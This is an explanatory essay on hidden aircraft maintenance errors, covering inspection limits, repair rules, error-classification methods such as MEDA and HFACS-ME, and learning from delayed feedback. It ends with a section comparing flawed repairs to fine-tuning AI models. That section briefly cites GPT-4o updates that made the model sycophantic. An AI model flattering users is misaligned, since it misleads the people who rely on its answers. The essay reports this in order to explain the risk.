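Inspectors looked at the inside of Flight 611's rear fuselage in 1987, 1993 and 1998. If each inspection had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding the crack, the three together had an 88 per cent chance. But if the crack had not yet come through the skin, the chance was zero each time. The six C checks that missed the Japan Air Lines bulkhead cracks were not independent either, because the same sheets and sealant covered the joint at every check.

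Changing the inspection method is therefore much more useful than repeating an inspection that cannot work. After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to look for tail-strike repairs on every 747. The FAA said some operators could remove the doubler and examine the skin before the doubler had made 10,000 flights. Others, depending on the doubler's size and position, had to inspect from inside with a lower-frequency eddy current probe or examine the surrounding skin closely from outside. If they found scratches, they had to remove the doubler within 1,000 flights or 18 months.

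### How the rules developed

Early design rules required jets to withstand fatigue or the failure of a part, but did not ensure that anybody would find the damage in time. In 1978 the FAA began requiring damage tolerance in new types of aircraft, which left out the 747, an older design. From 1984 the agency ordered extra inspections for older types, but most of those orders covered only the original structure, not later repairs.

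In April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its upper fuselage over Hawaii after many small cracks joined up. One person died. The FAA set up a task force on ageing aircraft, and old repairs were the last item on its list of jobs. Its members examined 356 fuselage repairs on 30 stored aircraft in 1992, and manufacturers surveyed another 695 on 35 aircraft two years later. About 40 per cent needed only normal inspections. The other 60 per cent needed a closer assessment, mostly because of their size or their distance from other repairs. The surveyors thought the repairs were generally of good quality, and the FAA concluded that old repairs were a long-term concern but not an immediate danger.

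The resulting rule took effect on 25 May 2000, exactly two years before the crash. It applied to 11 older aircraft models and covered only the skin, doors and bulkheads that hold cabin pressure. Airlines had to adopt an assessment programme by the time an aircraft had made 75 per cent of the flights it was designed for, or within a year if it was already past that point. For the 747, they had to adopt the programme by 15,000 flights, but the assessment itself could begin as late as 22,000.

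The Aviation Safety Council criticised the 22,000-flight limit because it came mainly from fatigue tests on factory-built structure and did not account for differences in airlines' workmanship. Boeing replied that the joints it had tested had the same details as a standard skin repair, and that airlines already had to open up most of the fuselage at that age. Boeing's argument holds for a repair done to the manual, but not for one like Flight 611's, which no test had represented.

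The next rule came from a 1991 law in which Congress told the FAA to ensure that ageing aircraft stayed safe. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance Data for Repairs and Alterations* (2007) requires manufacturers to identify all structure where fatigue could contribute to a catastrophe, including the wings and tail, and to provide inspection data for repairs there. Airlines must add those inspections to their maintenance programmes. The FAA's accompanying guidance is *Damage Tolerance Inspections for Repairs and Alterations* (2007), better known as AC 120-93, which the FAA still listed as active in November 2025.

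### What the rules leave uncovered

The rules are much better suited to aging repairs that were done properly than to bad repairs that look sound. When the FAA wrote the 2000 rule, it noted that no accident had been traced to a repair done properly from the original instructions. Its main worry was that good repairs might not meet newer standards. A technician sorting repairs by size, position and visible condition could easily misclassify a neat doubler covering scratches that had not been cut out. After Flight 611, the FAA acknowledged that routine inspections generally can't be relied on to find damage from an improper repair, and that hidden damage needs inspections designed for it.

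The 2003 order to look for tail-strike repairs covered only one type of aircraft and one part of the fuselage. The NTSB asked the FAA to look on all large airliners for repairs that might be hiding damage, and to inspect those repairs in a similar way. It also asked for warnings in manufacturers' repair manuals. The FAA states that the accident led to no general policy or regulation.

Coverage also depends on where and how an aircraft flies. The 2007 rule changed the operating requirements for US airlines and some foreign operations but left out many private and charter flights. In Taiwan the repair assessment programme was voluntary until after the crash, when the regulator made it compulsory and told airlines to check all earlier fuselage repairs against approved data. The researchers Han and Zhang note that China's design rule applied damage tolerance to the original structure but did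 not cover inspections after repairs and alterations.

After Flight 611, airlines discovered that workers preparing aircraft for repainting had scored the skin while cutting away old sealant with utility knives. The FAA says the industry took the score lines seriously mainly because of what the scratches on Flight 611 had done. A survey of repairs would not have found this damage, because the workers were only removing sealant and nobody would have recorded it as a repair.

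## Finding out why a maintenance error was made

When an accident or a later check exposes bad work, investigators usually learn what the mechanic did before they learn why. The remedy depends on why the mechanic made the error. A mechanic who forgot a seal needs a better reminder, but one who assumed the seal was already on the part needs clearer packaging or a different instruction.

For months, Eastern Airlines applied the wrong remedy to a recurring maintenance problem. *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (Hobbs, 2008) describes the magnetic plugs in the oil systems of the airline's Lockheed L-1011 engines, which collected metal particles that could warn of engine trouble. Over 20 months, the plugs and their rubber seals caused 12 incidents in which engines were shut down in flight or aircraft made unscheduled landings. Each time, managers blamed the mechanics rather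 than the procedure, and responded with discipline and training.

Then, one night in 1983, two mechanics fitted plugs without seals to all three engines of one aircraft. They normally collected plugs from the foreman's office, with the seals already on. That night the office had none, so one of them took three from the stockroom, which came without seals in bags tagged as fit for use. He fitted two of them by feel, and his colleague fitted the third. They turned each engine on its starter for about ten seconds and saw no leak. On the way to the Bahamas the crew shut down the centre engine, and the other two failed as the aircraft flew back towards Miami. The crew restarted the centre engine at about 4,000 feet and landed safely with 172 people aboard. Punishing the earlier mechanics had not stopped the stockroom from supplying plugs without seals.

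### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

James Reason, the psychologist who devised the example of the bolt with eight nuts, sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. In a *slip*, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly because their attention wanders. In a *lapse*, the person forgets a step. In a *mistake*, the person does what they planned but the plan is wrong, either because they applied a familiar rule where it didn't fit or because the job was unfamiliar. In a *violation*, the person deliberately breaks a rule, usually without meaning to cause harm.

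Hobbs suggests imagining what the person would have said on discovering the error. The table lists his error types and the share of each in a survey of Australian aircraft engineers (described below), which used slightly different names for the types.

| Type | What the mechanic might say | Share of Australian reports |
|---|---|---|
| Memory lapse | "I forgot" | 18% |
| Violation, or procedure shortcut | "Nobody follows that procedure" | 16% |
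| Slip | "I didn't mean to do that" | 13% |
| Mistake from lack of knowledge | "I didn't understand what I had to do" | 12% |
| Mistake from a wrong assumption | "I assumed it was safe" | 11% |
| Failure to see | "I didn't notice" | 6% |

The remaining reports involved technical failures, correct work that still led to trouble, or behaviour that the researchers couldn't classify.

Skipping required steps can be a deliberate violation or the result of a misunderstanding. In January 2003 a mechanic was adjusting the elevator cables of an Air Midwest Beech 1900D for the first time, with an inspector training him on the job. Both thought that only the steps about cable tension applied, so they skipped the rest of the procedure. The adjustment cut the elevator's nose-down movement to about half. The aircraft made nine flights with lighter loads, then crashed on the tenth, overloaded and tail-heavy,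 killing all 21 people aboard. The mechanic had misunderstood the manual. A clearer manual might have prevented the error, but a warning to follow procedures would not have, because he thought he was following them.

### Active failures, latent failures and Swiss cheese

Reason also separated *active failures*, the unsafe acts of people working directly with the system, from *latent failures*, weaknesses that managers, designers or others had left in it earlier. He later preferred the term *latent conditions*. A mechanic's fitting of the wrong bolt can be either, depending on whose work the investigator is studying. It is a latent failure in a study of the flight crew, but in a study of the hangar it is the active failure, and the short staffing and missing inspection are the latent ones.

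Reason's *Swiss cheese model* represents a system's defences as slices of cheese with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through. Hobbs adapted the model to maintenance. The investigator works backwards from the accident to the individual's action, then to local conditions such as time pressure and to risk controls such as inspections, and finally to the organisation's decisions, asking at each stage what allowed the failure.

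The picture is a useful reminder to look past the last person who touched the aircraft, but it can make several defences look safer than they are. Checks that miss the same kind of error fail together, as the two paperwork checks of the Japan Air Lines repair did.

### The Dirty Dozen and HFACS-ME

Gordon Dupont, a Canadian accident investigator, wanted something mechanics could remember. In 1993 he and colleagues at Canada's transport ministry read between 1,500 and 2,000 reports that blamed human error, and reduced the causes to 12, now known as the *Dirty Dozen*:

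- lack of communication, teamwork, knowledge, resources, assertiveness or awareness
- complacency, distraction, fatigue, stress and pressure
- *norms*, the unwritten habits of a workplace

Instructors and supervisors use Dupont's Dirty Dozen list in training and as a prompt before a job. In *Revisiting the Dirty Dozen* (Boyer, 2026), Dupont argues that it is just as relevant today. It works less well as an explanation, because a category such as "lack of awareness" mostly restates that someone failed to notice something, and an investigator who stops there has little to change. In *Application of Dupont's Dirty Dozen Framework to Commercial Aviation Maintenance Incidents*, Mellema instead used the list to compare evidence. Maintenance experts sorted one airline's event and hazard reports into the 12 categories, and Mellema matched staff survey answers to the same categories.

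The US Navy wanted a way to compare hundreds of accidents. It already sorted the causes of flying accidents with the *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), which builds on Reason's active and latent failures. Schmidt, Schmorrow and Hardee (1998) adapted it for mechanics in *A Preliminary Human Factors Analysis of Naval Aviation Maintenance Related Mishaps*, and this version became HFACS-ME ("maintenance extension"). A coder reads a finished investigation and records the mechanic's errors and violations, then the conditions behind them, such as the mechanic's fitness and training, the workplace and the supervision. Coding many accidents the same way lets the Navy see which conditions recur.

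Schmidt, Figlock and Schmorrow (2000), in *Assessing Naval Aviation Maintenance Safety Error Reporting, Data Management, and Trend Analysis*, applied it to 470 naval maintenance accidents from the fiscal years 1990 to 1997. About 80 per cent of the investigations had found an error by a maintainer and about 40 per cent a violation, so at least about a fifth must have found both.

### Boeing's interview

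HFACS-ME depends on what the original investigator wrote down. Investigators can collect that information with Boeing's *Maintenance Error Decision Aid* (MEDA), which came into use in the mid-1990s. Boeing now calls it the Maintenance *Event* Decision Aid because airlines kept finding violations as well as errors. In its *Maintenance Event Decision Aid (MEDA) User's Guide* (2022), Boeing assumes that nobody causes an event on purpose, that an error typically has three to five contributing factors, and that managers control an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of those factors.

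An investigation has eight steps:

1. An event occurs, such as a delay, an injury or a fault that somebody finds later.
2. The airline establishes that a mechanic's or inspector's work contributed to it.
3. It finds the people who did the work.
4. An investigator interviews them about the errors, any violations, the contributing factors and their ideas for improvement.
5. The investigator follows up, perhaps by examining a tool or talking to the parts store.
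6. The results go into a database.
7. Managers change the contributing factors.
8. They tell the staff what has changed.

The interview takes between 15 minutes and two hours. The interviewer reads the task instructions beforehand and picks a neutral room rather than a supervisor's office. If several people did the job, the interviewer interviews them separately, because one person's account can alter another's memory. Boeing advises against using a tape recorder because it makes the conversation feel like a criminal investigation.

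The interviewer asks the mechanic to think back to the situation, then to describe the whole job, and doesn't interrupt. The interviewer then asks detailed questions, many of them some form of "why?". For example, if a mechanic was tired after five hours' sleep, the interviewer asks why, and may learn that the airline was short of staff and had asked for eight hours of overtime. Finally, the interviewer goes through the factors on Boeing's form that haven't come up, and asks what the mechanic would change.

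Boeing also sets rules for writing down causes. Investigators must identify a preceding cause for every error and every departure from procedure, and show how that cause led to it. They can't use words such as "poorly" and "inadequate", because these are too vague to show what needs fixing. A failure to act counts as a cause only if the person had a duty to act. Investigators must also record causes they can't change.

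### The windscreen bolts, worked through MEDA

MEDA didn't exist when British Airways Flight 5390 lost its windscreen in 1990, so this is a reconstruction from the accident report. The *event* was a diversion with an injured captain. The *system failure*, in Boeing's terms, was an installation failure, because the wrong part was fitted. The shift manager's *errors* were assuming that the old bolts were the right type and choosing thinner replacements by eye. He also departed from procedure by not checking the parts catalogue and setting his screwdriver above the specified torque.

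The faded labels on the parts drawers don't explain the error, because the manager hadn't used them. Boeing's guide gives faded labels as an example of a contributing factor, with new labels as the fix, but here the investigator couldn't show how the labels led to the error, and new ones probably wouldn't have prevented it. The catalogue's misleading drawing doesn't explain the error either, because the manager never looked at it. Both still deserved correction for the sake of the next mechanic.

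| Heading on Boeing's form | How it contributed | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | The main store had too few of the bolts he wanted, so he went to unattended drawers | Issue a full set of windscreen bolts by catalogue number |
| Parts | The thinner bolt screwed into the same nut and had no identifying mark | Mark the bolts, or keep the thinner type away from windscreen work |
| Equipment | The platform made him stretch, so his hand hid the bolt heads as he tightened them | Provide a platform that reaches across the nose |
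| Communication | The stores supervisor named the right bolt but didn't insist | Let stores staff refuse to issue a part that doesn't match the catalogue |
| Organisation | Two engineers were away, so he did the job himself, and no rule required a second inspection | Require an independent inspection of every windscreen |

The rule about duties matters in the last row because nobody had a duty to inspect the windscreen, so "the inspector failed to check" would have been a false cause. The cause was that no inspection was required, which only the airline or the regulator could correct.

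The interviewer would still have to ask why the manager had skipped the catalogue. Boeing lists several possible answers, including a one-off shortcut, one person's habit and the normal practice of the whole group. The accident investigators thought he had probably worked this way for some time. If his colleagues did the same, retraining him alone would leave the risk in place, and if he was the only one, British Airways would also have to ask why nobody had noticed.

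### What mechanics report

In late 1998 Australia's accident investigators sent a questionnaire to about 4,600 licensed aircraft engineers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reported in 2001 that 1,359 of them, about 29 per cent, had replied, and that 610 of those had described an event that could have threatened an aircraft or a worker. People's actions played a part in more than 95 per cent of these events. Few had serious consequences, and somebody usually corrected the problem before flight.

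The engineers most often mentioned time pressure (about 24 per cent of events), followed by equipment (14 per cent), and then training, fatigue and coordination (about 12 per cent each). *Associations between errors and contributing factors in aircraft maintenance* (Hobbs and Williamson, 2003) analysed 619 reports and linked memory lapses to fatigue, and violations to time pressure. In the ATSB's figures, lapses were almost twice as common in events involving fatigue as in events overall. Refresher training would do little to stop a tired mechanic who knows the job from forgetting a step.

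Shortcuts often caused damage by letting another error go undetected. One engineer forgot to fill an engine's oil tank, then skipped the test run because time was short, and the engine was extensively damaged. Either act alone would probably have been harmless, since the test could have exposed the empty tank.

Reason's bolt example suggests that refitting should produce many omissions, and some counts support this. In 1993 Boeing researchers classified 122 maintenance events involving human factors. Omissions made up 56 per cent, incorrect installations 30 per cent and wrong parts 8 per cent. In the Australian survey, incomplete installations, incorrect assembly, wrong parts and missing parts together made up only about 22 per cent. The gap is probably due more to what was counted than to how Australian mechanics work, because the survey included falls, towing collisions and equipment that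 injured workers.

### The early hours

The ATSB also asked everyone who replied, including those with nothing to report, when they had last been at work. Fewer people work at night, so this allowed a fairer comparison between times of day. Among the 340 events on large airlines' aircraft whose time was known, the risk for each person at work was highest at around 3 a.m. The exact hour is uncertain because there were only about 14 events for each hour of the day, but studies of ships, lorries and trains show a similar pattern. According to Hobbs, sleepiness mainly causes lapses and failures to see, and seems less likely to cause misunderstandings.

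In a separate survey, *Personal and work factors that predict fatigue-related errors in aircraft maintenance engineering*, Signal, van den Berg and Mulrine found that 22 per cent of maintenance staff said tiredness had caused them to make an error in the past month. For some groups, sleeping less than six and a half hours raised the odds of reporting such an error fivefold. Unexpected roster changes also predicted these errors. The survey relied on people's own judgement that tiredness was to blame, which is hard to check.

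### Does MEDA work?

Rankin, Hibit and colleagues (2000), in *Development and evaluation of the Maintenance Error Decision Aid (MEDA) process*, tested the method at eight airlines and one repair station, using five surveys, two meetings and the completed forms. Staff found it easy to use, and mechanics said it didn't intimidate them. Investigations identified an average of 3.4 contributing factors. Seven of the nine organisations kept an error investigation process after the trial. The researchers later advised more than 60 organisations, about two-thirds of which appeared to be using MEDA.

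These results show that airlines can use MEDA and mostly want to. The researchers measured opinions and uptake and had no comparison group, so the results don't show that MEDA reduces errors. Operators have reported benefits, and AviationPros' *Maintenance Error Decision Aid (MEDA)* lists a 16 per cent cut in mechanical delays among them. But an airline that adopts MEDA may be improving other things at the same time, and airlines with disappointing results have less reason to publicise them.

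### Objections to the models

Critics argue that these models describe accidents without explaining them. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objected that the Swiss cheese model doesn't show what the holes are, why they are there, or how they come to line up. Any accident fits it, so no accident could prove it wrong. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) notes that Reason published his first model of organisational accidents ten years before the Swiss cheese version, with many variants in between. The Swiss cheese picture simplifies this longer theory, and it can still help an investigator decide where to look, even if it doesn't predict anything.

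That defence is weaker for MEDA, because airlines spend money based on its results. If every error must have a preceding cause, an investigator can't conclude that a competent, rested mechanic with good tools simply slipped. The average of 3.4 factors must therefore partly reflect the rules for filling in the form.

A related objection is that every organisation has latent conditions, such as staff shortages, awkward manuals and tight schedules, so an investigator who looks for them after an accident will find some. Reason discussed this problem in a 2006 review of his model with the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Jean Paries. To show that time pressure causes errors, researchers need to know how common it is on jobs that go well. Pressure in 24 per cent of events would mean little if mechanics were under pressure on 24 per cent of all jobs. The ATSB had such a baseline only for the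 time of day, which makes the 3 a.m. finding more convincing than its list of factors.

Hobbs and Williamson (2002), in *Unsafe acts and unsafe outcomes in aircraft maintenance*, asked whether mechanics who admit to more unsafe acts are also involved in more safety events, and found that this was true for violations. Newman and Scott (2022), in *Identifying the Important Contributory Factors From Maintenance Error Decision Aid (MEDA) Data*, classified 138 reports and tested both how often factors appeared and how strongly they were associated. Communication appeared only moderately often but showed a highly significant association, so an airline that ranked factors by frequency could have overlooked it.

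Investigators may also classify the same event differently. *Human Factors Analysis of Naval Transport Aircraft Maintenance* (1999) reports a kappa of 0.78 between two judges who separately coded 124 naval maintenance reports with HFACS-ME. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance alone and 1 for perfect agreement. If the judges would have agreed on half the codes by chance, a kappa of 0.78 means they agreed on about 89 per cent. That is good, but two judges working on one study are likely to agree more than investigators at dozens of airlines. Disagreement matters most in cases like Air Midwest, where a skipped step could be a violation or a misunderstanding, because the label may decide whether someone is punished.

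Estimates of how often maintenance plays a part in accidents depend on the definition used. *Latent Failures in the Hangar* (Hobbs, 2004) reports that maintenance was the "primary cause" of about 4 per cent of accidents worldwide that destroyed airliners, against more than 60 per cent for flight crews. The ATSB cites an estimate that maintenance contributed to 12 per cent of major accidents. John Goglia, a former NTSB member, counted it as implicated in seven of 14 recent accidents to US airlines. These figures are compatible because an accident can have many contributors but only one primary cause, and 14 accidents are a small sample. Comparisons over time need to use a single definition.

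### Honest errors and knowing shortcuts

All these methods depend on mechanics talking, and many have good reason not to. Hobbs describes companies that suspended people without pay for several days, or dismissed them, for common errors such as leaving an oil cap loose. In the Australian survey, 63 per cent of engineers had corrected a colleague's error in the past year without recording it, to protect the colleague from blame. Airlines had received official reports of 88 per cent of the events that damaged an aircraft, but only half of those in which someone caught and corrected the error, so they missed many of the errors they could have learned from with the least harm.

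A *just culture* is an attempt to get those reports by letting staff report honest errors without punishment, though reckless conduct still has consequences. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority encouraged airlines to adopt such schemes and said that "unpremeditated or inadvertent lapses" should not lead to punishment. US airlines introduced similar programmes for mechanics.

Deliberate shortcuts are harder to judge than honest errors. Mechanics choose to take them, and those who take more are involved in more incidents, so there is a case for discipline. Boeing accepts that punishment may discourage violations, though it won't stop other people from making the same honest error. But shortcuts are also common. In a European study, 34 per cent of mechanics said they had departed from the formal procedure on their most recent task. More than 30 per cent of the Australian engineers had skipped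 a functional check or engine run in the past year, and a similar share had signed off a job before it was finished. One of these engineers described managers who demanded that staff follow procedures to the letter, then told them "not to be obstructive and to use common sense".

An airline that punished every shortcut would have to discipline a large part of its workforce. In practice it would punish the few whose shortcuts happened to end badly, and everyone else would learn to keep quiet about theirs. Ignoring shortcuts is no better, because a skipped test leaves earlier errors undetected.

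The fairest approach is to ask whether a competent colleague under the same pressure would have done the same, and to ignore the outcome. If most of the shift skips a test, managers should make the test workable, tell everyone it is compulsory, and then enforce it. If one mechanic knew the danger and took a risk that colleagues refused, discipline is reasonable even if nothing went wrong. The ATSB recommended that maintenance organisations set out in advance what will happen to someone who reports an error, since a mechanic who has skipped a test has to decide whether to admit it while no one else knows.

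## Learning when the consequences come late

Mechanics can report only the errors they know about. When a repair fails years later, the people who did it may have retired or forgotten the job, and they have probably done the same work the same way many times since.

People can learn from a quick failure without an investigation. If an engine won't start after a mechanic has reconnected it, the mechanic finds the mistake and remembers it. But after a Boeing team repaired the Japan Air Lines bulkhead, the cabin held its pressure on the ground and on two test flights, and the aircraft flew normally for seven years. The early flights were no evidence that the joint was sound, because a joint with 70 per cent of its strength would have survived them as surely as a perfect one. People can still easily count each flight in the repair's favour. The Clapham Junction technician's habits with old wires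 probably also went uncorrected partly because they had done no harm for years.

Delay also destroys evidence. The Clapham technician could not remember the job two weeks later. Less than four months after someone closed the door plug at Renton, no Boeing employee interviewed said they knew who had done it. Twenty-two years after its tail repair, China Airlines had no drawings or work cards for the job, and two retired men disagreed about what had happened.

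While a faulty repair lies dormant, other jobs and faults pile up, and any of them could be the cause of a later failure. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* reports computer experiments in which learning became exponentially more complex as the delay grew. If a workshop chooses between two methods each week and the results take ten weeks to appear, 1,024 different sequences of choices could lie behind any one result.

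### When experience can be trusted

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the skill of experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that intuition becomes skilled only when the work has stable patterns to learn and people have long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". How confident someone feels is a poor guide to whether they are right.

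Aircraft maintenance easily meets the condition about stable patterns, since metal and bolts behave in regular ways. Whether it meets the feedback condition depends on the task. A mechanic learns within minutes whether a part fits, but almost never learns whether a riveted joint lasted 20,000 flights. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture *fractionated* expertise and think it is normal. It encourages overconfidence, because people who are good at one part of a job find it hard to tell where their skill ends. The Birmingham shift manager probably had good reason to trust the feel of a torque screwdriver, but only on jobs where the bolts fitted.

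People can also learn false lessons from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. Something similar may have happened with the RAF bombers that needed more repairs just after an inspection. A crew chief could easily have taken those repairs as proof that the aircraft needed inspecting more often.

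### Experiments with delayed results

Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done* describes research in which volunteers fight a simulated forest fire by sending out units and watching the results on a map. In earlier studies, people coped with the time that units took to travel and put out a fire, mostly by responding quickly and in force. They had "considerable problems" when there was a hidden lag or when reports arrived late. The suggested explanation is that people can see a unit travelling but have to infer the other delays. The delay between a faulty repair and its consequences is also hidden when a crack grows under sealant.

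*Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, by Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, begins with a factory where managers raised output by cutting maintenance. The gain was immediate and the breakdowns came later, so the managers concluded that pressure worked. The researchers then simulated a manager who divides staff time among three activities and learns from the results over 240 periods. They tried four ways of learning, from simple trial and error to statistical analysis.

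With no delay, all four methods averaged between 94 and almost 100 per cent of the best possible result. Picking a division at random and sticking to it gave about 75 per cent. The researchers then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the simulated manager still believed that everything worked immediately. As the delay lengthened, all four methods did worse than the random choice. Many simulated managers also settled on a poor policy as the best available and stopped searching.

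The model is harsh because the simulated manager can never discover the delay. But across thousands of runs, results got worse as the gap between the real and believed delays widened. This is mildly encouraging for maintenance, because engineers who know that fatigue takes thousands of flights have no reason to treat a year without trouble as a success.

Experience doesn't necessarily help people learn when consequences are delayed. Rahmandad and Gary's *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (2020) describes two experiments with a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both ordinary participants and experienced managers towards strategies that produced quick gains. The managers also trusted their existing beliefs more, and did worse than the ordinary participants when the task didn't match those beliefs.

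### How many flawed units are already in service

A late failure also means that many more units may share the flaw by the time anyone knows about it. A simple estimate is

flawed units in service at the first failure ≈ rate of flawed interventions × latency

Suppose a faulty method produces one flawed unit a week. The figures leave out the unit that failed.

| Latency | Other flawed units in service at the first failure |
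|---|---|
| One day | 0.14, so usually none |
| Eight weeks | 8 |
| Seven years | 365 |

The estimate assumes that the rate is steady, that every flawed unit lasts equally long, and that nobody finds or retires any of them in the meantime. It also applies only to repeated errors, because a one-off mistake leaves one flawed unit however long it takes to fail.

Latency usually varies, so the units that fail soonest give an early warning. Suppose a flawed unit is equally likely to fail on any day, with an average latency of seven years, as might be true of a loose wire that fails when somebody knocks it. At one flawed job a week, the first failure would come after about 24 weeks on average, with about 24 flawed units in service instead of the 365 there would be if every unit lasted exactly seven years. An early failure is easier to dismiss as bad luck, though, because the other units are still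 working.

Damage that has to grow gives much less warning. If latencies were spread evenly between five and nine years, the first failure would come after about five years and four months, with about 280 flawed units in service. In both examples, the number of flawed units is roughly the weekly rate multiplied by the time since the faulty method began, which is a better rule when latency varies.

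### What inspectors found after the first failure

| Accident | Latency | Rough estimate | What later inspections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways 5390 | 27 hours | None | No thin bolts on the airline's other One-Elevens |
| American Airlines 191 | Eight weeks | About one more at American | Four more at American, two at Continental |
| Japan Air Lines 123 | Seven years | None, as the repair was a one-off | No cracks in six other short-range 747s |
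| Alaska Airlines 261 | No starting date | No rate to work from | Six of Alaska's 34 aircraft failed, and 16 of 1,073 elsewhere |
| UPS 2976 | Not a repair error | Does not apply | Three of UPS's 26 MD-11s had displaced bearing races |

The estimate works well for British Airways, where the error didn't have time to spread in a day. The airline's short bolts, which caused no failure, had accumulated unnoticed on three aircraft.

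The estimate is too low for American. The airline cracked five flanges in the ten months or so after it issued its forklift instructions, about one every two months. At that rate, eight weeks' work should have produced one more cracked flange, but inspectors found four. The flange that failed had a much longer crack than the others, so it probably broke long before they would have. Counting from when the airline started using the method fits better, but the rate comes from the same inspections, so this is hardly an independent test.

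The Alaska inspections are the best example of a fleet check catching a problem before it could cause another disaster. Learmount and Norris reported that Boeing recommended the inspections nine days after the crash, and that they almost immediately turned up metal shavings on two more of the airline's aircraft. The FAA then made the inspection compulsory, in an order affecting about 1,900 aircraft worldwide, and told operators to report their findings at once.

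### Substitutes for late feedback

A fleet inspection still needs a first failure, or at least a first discovery. Airlines and railways have several ways to learn sooner.

Near-miss reporting relies on somebody noticing an error and somebody else acting on the report. Wiring faults at Oxted revealed the missing wire counts three years before the Clapham Junction crash. RailTarget, a trade publication, sums up the inquiry's finding as "paper lessons but inadequate change". Reporting also misses errors that look like good work, because nobody notices them.

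*Sampling finished work* can find those errors if inspectors look behind the panel or take the work apart, and it is more likely to catch common errors than rare ones. The forklift method damaged nine flanges in 76 jobs. If inspectors had closely examined ten flanges at random from those jobs, they would have had about a 74 per cent chance of finding at least one crack. For an error that occurs once in a thousand jobs, ten checks would give them a 1 per cent chance, and they would need nearly 700 for an even chance. Taking work apart also costs money and risks refitting it wrongly, so the repairs on stored aircraft that the FAA's task force examined were a sensible place to look.

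In 1990, British Airways staff could report deficiencies and hear what had been done about them, and managers regularly sampled finished work. Neither system stopped the Birmingham shift manager from skipping the parts catalogue.

*Audits* check whether an organisation has sound procedures and follows them. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs a safety audit, and IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives audited airlines 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for the rest. This gap overstates the audit's effect, because airlines outside the scheme fly mostly turboprops, which had about four times the accident rate of jets that year. Well-run airlines may also be more likely to seek an audit. An audit can also miss a faulty repair if the records look correct, as they did in the Japan Air Lines repair file.

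*Sharing defects* lets one operator learn from another's failure. According to Hansard (1990), Britain's aviation regulator sent One-Eleven operators a notice about the bolts within two days of the windscreen accident. Another airline found short bolts too. By contrast, other airlines received a paragraph about Continental's forklift damage that did not mention the forklift.

Sharing measurements can help people learn before anything breaks. After the Alaska crash, the NTSB recommended that operators and overhaul shops send jackscrew wear data to the FAA, which could use it to judge how often mechanics should check for wear. It also wanted shops to tell customers how much wear an overhauled jackscrew had. For a part that wears gradually, sharing measurements is probably the best substitute for learning from failures, because the data can reveal a fast-wearing nut years before it fails.

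Lessons from accidents spread less well than they should. IATA (2026) calculated that only 63 per cent of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 had produced a report that met international obligations, and only 19 per cent had in Africa. According to Airways' *IATA Raises Concern Over Missing Accident Reports* (2026), the association's safety director said in November that only about half of investigations lead to a published final report, and that there had been little improvement. IATA has set up a single database of safety recommendations, but it can't include recommendations from unfinished reports.

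People also forget lessons. RAIB warned in 2023 that the rail industry risked repeating old errors as experienced staff retired or moved to other jobs.

### The argument from aviation's safety record

The aviation industry has learned to fly very safely, even though the effects of some of its worst errors took years to appear. IATA counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million between 2012 and 2016. In 2025 there were eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or one in 4.8 million, and 394 people died on board.

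The accident record is a limited guide to dormant errors because it covers accidents of every kind. Many of them, such as a landing that runs off the end of the runway, give immediate feedback, and a fall in their number could hide a lack of progress on faulty repairs. Tail strikes, which led to the repairs on the Japan Air Lines and China Airlines 747s, were among the most common accidents in 2025. Nobody will know for years whether mechanics repaired all of those aircraft properly.

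Aviation also had advantages that made slow learning possible. Each crash was a catastrophe for the people involved, but the industry survived and had time to fix the remaining aircraft, partly because flawed aircraft didn't all fail at once. Regulators knew where the other aircraft were and could order airlines to inspect or ground them. Investigators could usually recover the broken part and work out its history from physical evidence, such as the stripes in the Japan Air Lines bulkhead and the strips of thread around Alaska's jackscrew.

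Under those conditions, an industry can wait to learn from its first failure. It has to find the error beforehand if one trigger can make every flawed copy fail at once, or if the failure would leave nothing to examine.

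## Hidden flaws from fine-tuning or patching an AI model

A bad repair usually endangers one aircraft, but a bad change to an AI model can reach all its users at once, because developers run many identical copies of a model and update them together. They also change models often. In about a year, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

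### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model consists mostly of *weights*, billions of numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into the next word. Developers first *pre-train* it on a huge amount of text, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. Each fine-tuning example usually pairs a request with the desired answer.

For each example, a program calculates how probable the model makes the desired answer. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is high when the model makes the answer unlikely. The program then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

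new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here *L* is the loss, *w* is the weight and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for thousands of examples.

Replacing an aircraft's windscreen doesn't change its landing gear, but fine-tuning a model changes weights that it uses for every request. A model with only two weights, both equal to 1, could answer a request by multiplying each weight by one feature of the request and adding the results.

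| Request | Features | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 1 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 1 and −2 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the developer wants the answer to A to be 8. The smallest change that achieves this makes the weights 3 and 2. The answer to B also rises from 3 to 7, although B wasn't a training example, because its features overlap with A's. The answer to C doesn't change because its features don't overlap with A's at all (2 × 1 + 1 × −2 = 0).

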